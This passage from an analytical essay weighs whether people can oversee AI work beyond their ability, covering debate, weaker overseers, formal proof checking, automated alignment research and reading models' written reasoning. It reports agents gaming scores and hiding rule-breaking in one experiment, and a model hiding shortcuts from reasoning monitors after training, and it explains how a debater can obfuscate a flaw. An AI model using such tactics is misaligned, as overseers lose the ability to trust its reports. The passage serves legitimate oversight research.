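is enough. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the second term is 10,000. The first is usually far larger. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a task give about a billion states, and a billion messages at one per second would take more than 30 years.

If both parties start with the same prior, however, about 1/(δε²) messages are enough, no matter how many states there are, as Scott Aaronson had already shown. That is 1,000 messages in this example. The term D therefore comes from assuming nothing about how the two priors are related. Nayebi rightly says that identical priors are too much to expect, even between two people. But a model trained on human writing has a lot in common with its users, so real cases lie somewhere between these extremes.

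An upper bound like this one can't show that agreement must take so long. Nayebi also proves a lower bound, showing that no method can reach agreement quickly when the number of tasks or agents grows exponentially. This lower bound supports a no-go claim, and since the agents in the proof are rational and willing to cooperate, Nayebi can argue that real cases will be harder. But the goal is very demanding, because the parties have to agree on every task. An employer and an employee never agree about every situation that might arise, so they manage with general rules and the instruction to ask when in doubt. The parties could also agree on something false, for instance if a model persuaded its supervisor of it.

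### Debate and the flaw nobody can find

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed helping a weak judge by having two AI systems argue. Suppose a company reports its total sales from a million receipts, and the judge has time to read only one. System A states the total and splits it into ten subtotals. System B, which earns a reward for exposing errors, picks a subtotal it considers wrong, and A splits that one into ten more. After six rounds they reach a single receipt, which the judge reads. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal is wrong at every stage, and B can find it by adding up the receipts. A therefore loses if it states a false total, even though the judge could not have checked all the receipts.

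Debate depends on B being able to find the error. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano, who had been testing debate with human players, described how A could prevent this. A splits a false claim into parts, only one of which is wrong, and neither side can work out which. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives the example of prime numbers. Suppose A claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. B knows the overall claim is false, because fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. But nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of such numbers, so B has to guess which range to challenge. It has one chance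 in a thousand of guessing right, and one in a million if A splits that range into 1,000 again.

The judge might allow B to say that A's argument contains a mistake B cannot locate, but then B could say the same about any honest argument. If the judge does not allow this, A can win with a false claim.

In the 2025 paper, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoid this by changing the rules. B, now called the estimator, gives a probability that each part of the argument is true. In the example, it would give 99.9% for each range. A then has to pick one estimate and argue that it is too high or too low. This gains A nothing, because A doesn't know where the factor is either, and 99.9% is a fair estimate without that knowledge. Yet a thousand such estimates give the overall claim little support. If we treat the parts as independent, the chance that all of them are true is only 37%.

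The guarantee requires the honest side to have a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion does not change when the estimates for its parts are slightly wrong. Without this condition, B could defeat an honest A by estimating a 99.9% probability for each of 1,000 true steps. Each error would be too small for A to expose, but together they would make the argument look doubtful. A conclusion drawn from many separate pieces of evidence is usually stable, but a proof with 1,000 steps may not be, since a single false step can invalidate it.

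It is unclear how many important questions have stable arguments. The theorem shows only that an honest debater has a computationally feasible way to win, and training might not find it. The judge must also answer the small questions correctly. Obfuscation is a problem for the original rules, but it doesn't show that debate cannot work.

### Weaker overseers in games

Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker models supervise stronger ones. They treated oversight as a game and gave the players Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. A player rated g points below an opponent wins with a probability of

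1/(1 + 10^(g/400)),

so a gap of 400 points means winning one game in eleven. A model's skill at oversight rises with its general ability, but only within a certain range. Below that range the model cannot play the game at all, and above it further ability makes no difference.

They also studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. The table applies the Elo formula to a total gap of 400 points, assuming the steps succeed or fail independently.

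| Number of steps | Success if the game favours neither side | Success if the game favours the overseer by 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

If the game favours neither side, adding steps makes oversight worse, because errors compound along the chain. If the game favours the overseer, two steps are better than one, but four are worse than two. Nested oversight therefore depends on finding tasks in which detecting a problem is easier than hiding it.

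Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed in four games when the system being overseen is 400 Elo points stronger in general capability than its overseer. The estimates were 52% in debates, 14% in Mafia, where players try to identify hidden opponents, 10% in finding a flaw deliberately hidden in code, and 9% in a simulated conflict. The rates were lower still for stronger systems. These are poor results for anyone hoping to rely on such methods, but they come from a few artificial games, and a better method of oversight would change them.

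Earlier experiments tested whether a strong model could learn from a weak teacher. In December 2023, researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. They measured how much of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and that of GPT-4 trained on correct labels this recovered. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time, and GPT-4 is right 90% of the time when trained on correct labels and 84% when trained on the teacher's, it has recovered (84 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 80%, of the gap. Their best method recovered nearly 80% on standard language tasks, but far less when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer. That result is the most worrying because developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

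A strong student can do better than its teacher if it already has the relevant knowledge and the labels mainly show it what the task is. But it may also learn the teacher's mistakes, especially if they follow a pattern. The researchers could tell which had happened because they had the right answers, which the supervisors of a superhuman system might not have. By April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* had described using language models to do research on scalable oversight itself, which raises the question of who can judge their research.

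### Where checking is cheap

A good checker can let people verify a proof that would take them years to read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. The proof had 17 million lines of Lean, which would take someone almost twelve years to read at one line every five seconds for 2,000 hours a year. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

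People can know that the result is true without following all 17 million lines. They need to confirm that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that its definitions are the usual ones, and that the checking program is sound. The statement and definitions are short compared with the proof, and the checker is the same for every theorem. So the general claim that people cannot judge work they could not do or follow is false.

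Checking by hand takes much more work. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave ten problems to five systems in October 2026. The best system solved nine. Thirty experts met for two days to grade the answers, even though the organisers had chosen problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. Experts could not grade a proof of 17 million lines this way.

Lean can help only if somebody can state precisely what the work has to achieve. People can do that for a theorem and for some software, but nobody has done it for "this model will not deceive its users", so researchers have to rely on tests for such goals.

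### Ten failures with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied how far tests can replace human judgement. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour with public tests, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 then looked for training methods to reduce each one in small open models. An agent read the literature, wrote up a method before seeing any results, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. It could keep trying for up to 48 hours.

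The design made it hard to get a good score without a real improvement. Each behaviour had three to five tests, and the agents never saw the test questions. The final score was a geometric mean, so a method that solved 90% of the problem on two tests and nothing on a third scored zero, instead of the 60% an ordinary average would give. Another test was hidden from the agents entirely. The methods also had to leave the model's general abilities largely intact and could not simply copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

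For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method improved the result on the hidden test. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they mostly held up in open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents optimised for only one test, however, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, which suggests that one test is not enough to define what people want.

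Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest that people build the tests, agents search for methods, and people then refine the best ones.

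They found cheating in about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4%) and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Others imitated the tests in their training data or concealed that they had broken a rule. The true rate may be higher, because monitoring can miss some cheating. Still, people supervised this research without following every experiment, because they had chosen good tests and kept some secret.

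### Choosing between research proposals

Many questions in safety research have no such score. The forum post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) mentions two: which numbers are worth improving, and whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge this kind of work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for safety research, and ten researchers in the field scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to say which one in each pair the researcher preferred.

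The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs, luck typically shifts a score by about five points either way, so Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance and the other models were not clearly above it. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, so doing well on those tests evidently does not make a model good at this task.

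Some of the models' errors have known causes. Changing the order of the two proposals shifted a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 affected pairs. This suggests that better instructions or training could close part of the gap.

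The human results are at least as important for the claim about oversight. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another's preferences only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Agreement reached 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements that researchers were very confident about after discussion, and 77% when they also removed pairs with similar scores. Even 77% agreement does not show that the researchers were right, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which succeeded. A forum commenter also calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, which may be too little to form a considered opinion.

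*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared proposals written by models with papers that researchers published later. Experts who did not know which were which rated the models' proposals closest to the papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. Critics of human oversight worry about this pattern because a hurried reader may notice the presentation first. On average, though, the presentation did not mislead these experts.

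### Reading a model's written reasoning

When nobody can check an answer directly, it may help to see how the model reached it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another model can check it for signs of cheating. This adds information only as long as the written reasoning accurately reflects how the model reached its answer.

Google's report *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) shows how easily training can spoil that record. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was also accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the shortcuts in the written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Google cites this as an example of why it does not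 penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

So developers can use the model's written reasoning to find problems, but they can't safely train the model to stop writing about them. Avoiding that training may not be enough, because a penalty for bad actions could in principle also affect how a model describes them. Models can also solve some tasks without writing anything down, and researchers then have to read the model's internal activity instead.

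A lack of visible problems is weak evidence that a model is reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Even a long run of passed tests is evidence only about situations like those in the tests, and only if the tests would have detected a failure.

### Verdicts by type of task

| Question | Theorems about control | Hidden flaws in debate | Weaker overseers | Work without a checker |
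|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof or guess? | Proofs, plus the assumption that real systems fit them | Rests on problems that people believe are intractable | Measurements and a model fitted to them | Measurements on small tests |
| Does it cover practice? | Hostile prompts, but not containment or agreement in general | Only arguments whose flaws neither side can find | A few artificial games | Proposals, but not the research that follows |
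| What grows, and how fast? | The number of states or tasks, often exponentially | The odds against finding the flaw, multiplied in each round | The failure rate, as the capability gap widens | Nobody has measured it |
| Can missing information come from elsewhere? | Partly, from shared knowledge and restrictions on the system | Yes, from probability estimates, if the argument is stable | Sometimes, from models of intermediate ability | Sometimes, from written reasoning or later results |
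| Have varied attempts failed for a known reason? | Not needed for the proofs | The original rules failed for a known reason, but newer rules avoid it | Too few attempts | Many models have failed, for reasons that are partly known |
| How much does the claimant's word count? | Not needed for the proofs | A lot, since Christiano had helped to propose debate | Little, since others can repeat the games | Some, since Anthropic would benefit from models that judge research well |

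People can supervise work that an exact checker can verify, such as a formal proof, even if no person could write or read it, so the no-go claim is wrong for these tasks. The claim would be more plausible if people often found that a formally correct result did not mean what they had intended.

When work has a measurable result but no exact checker, people can oversee it successfully if they use several different tests and keep some hidden. Chen and colleagues' experiment is good evidence for this, although it involved small models and well-known problems. It would be a warning sign if methods kept passing the hidden tests but failed in use.

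The claim is still undecided for questions that people can break down into small steps, such as whether a long financial report is accurate. Debate has a sound theoretical basis when the arguments are stable, but Engels and colleagues' results are discouraging. Experiments could help settle the claim by using questions whose answers the organisers know and the judge does not. If the judge's accuracy stayed high as the debaters became much more capable than the judge, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

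The claim is strongest for work that has no checker, no early result and no agreed way of dividing it up, such as deciding whether a safety method will still work on a much more capable model. Nobody has found a reliable way to oversee such work or shown that none can exist, and experts often disagree. To find out whether anyone's judgement deserves trust, researchers could record which proposal in each pair people and models prefer, carry out both, and count how often the preferred one turns out better.
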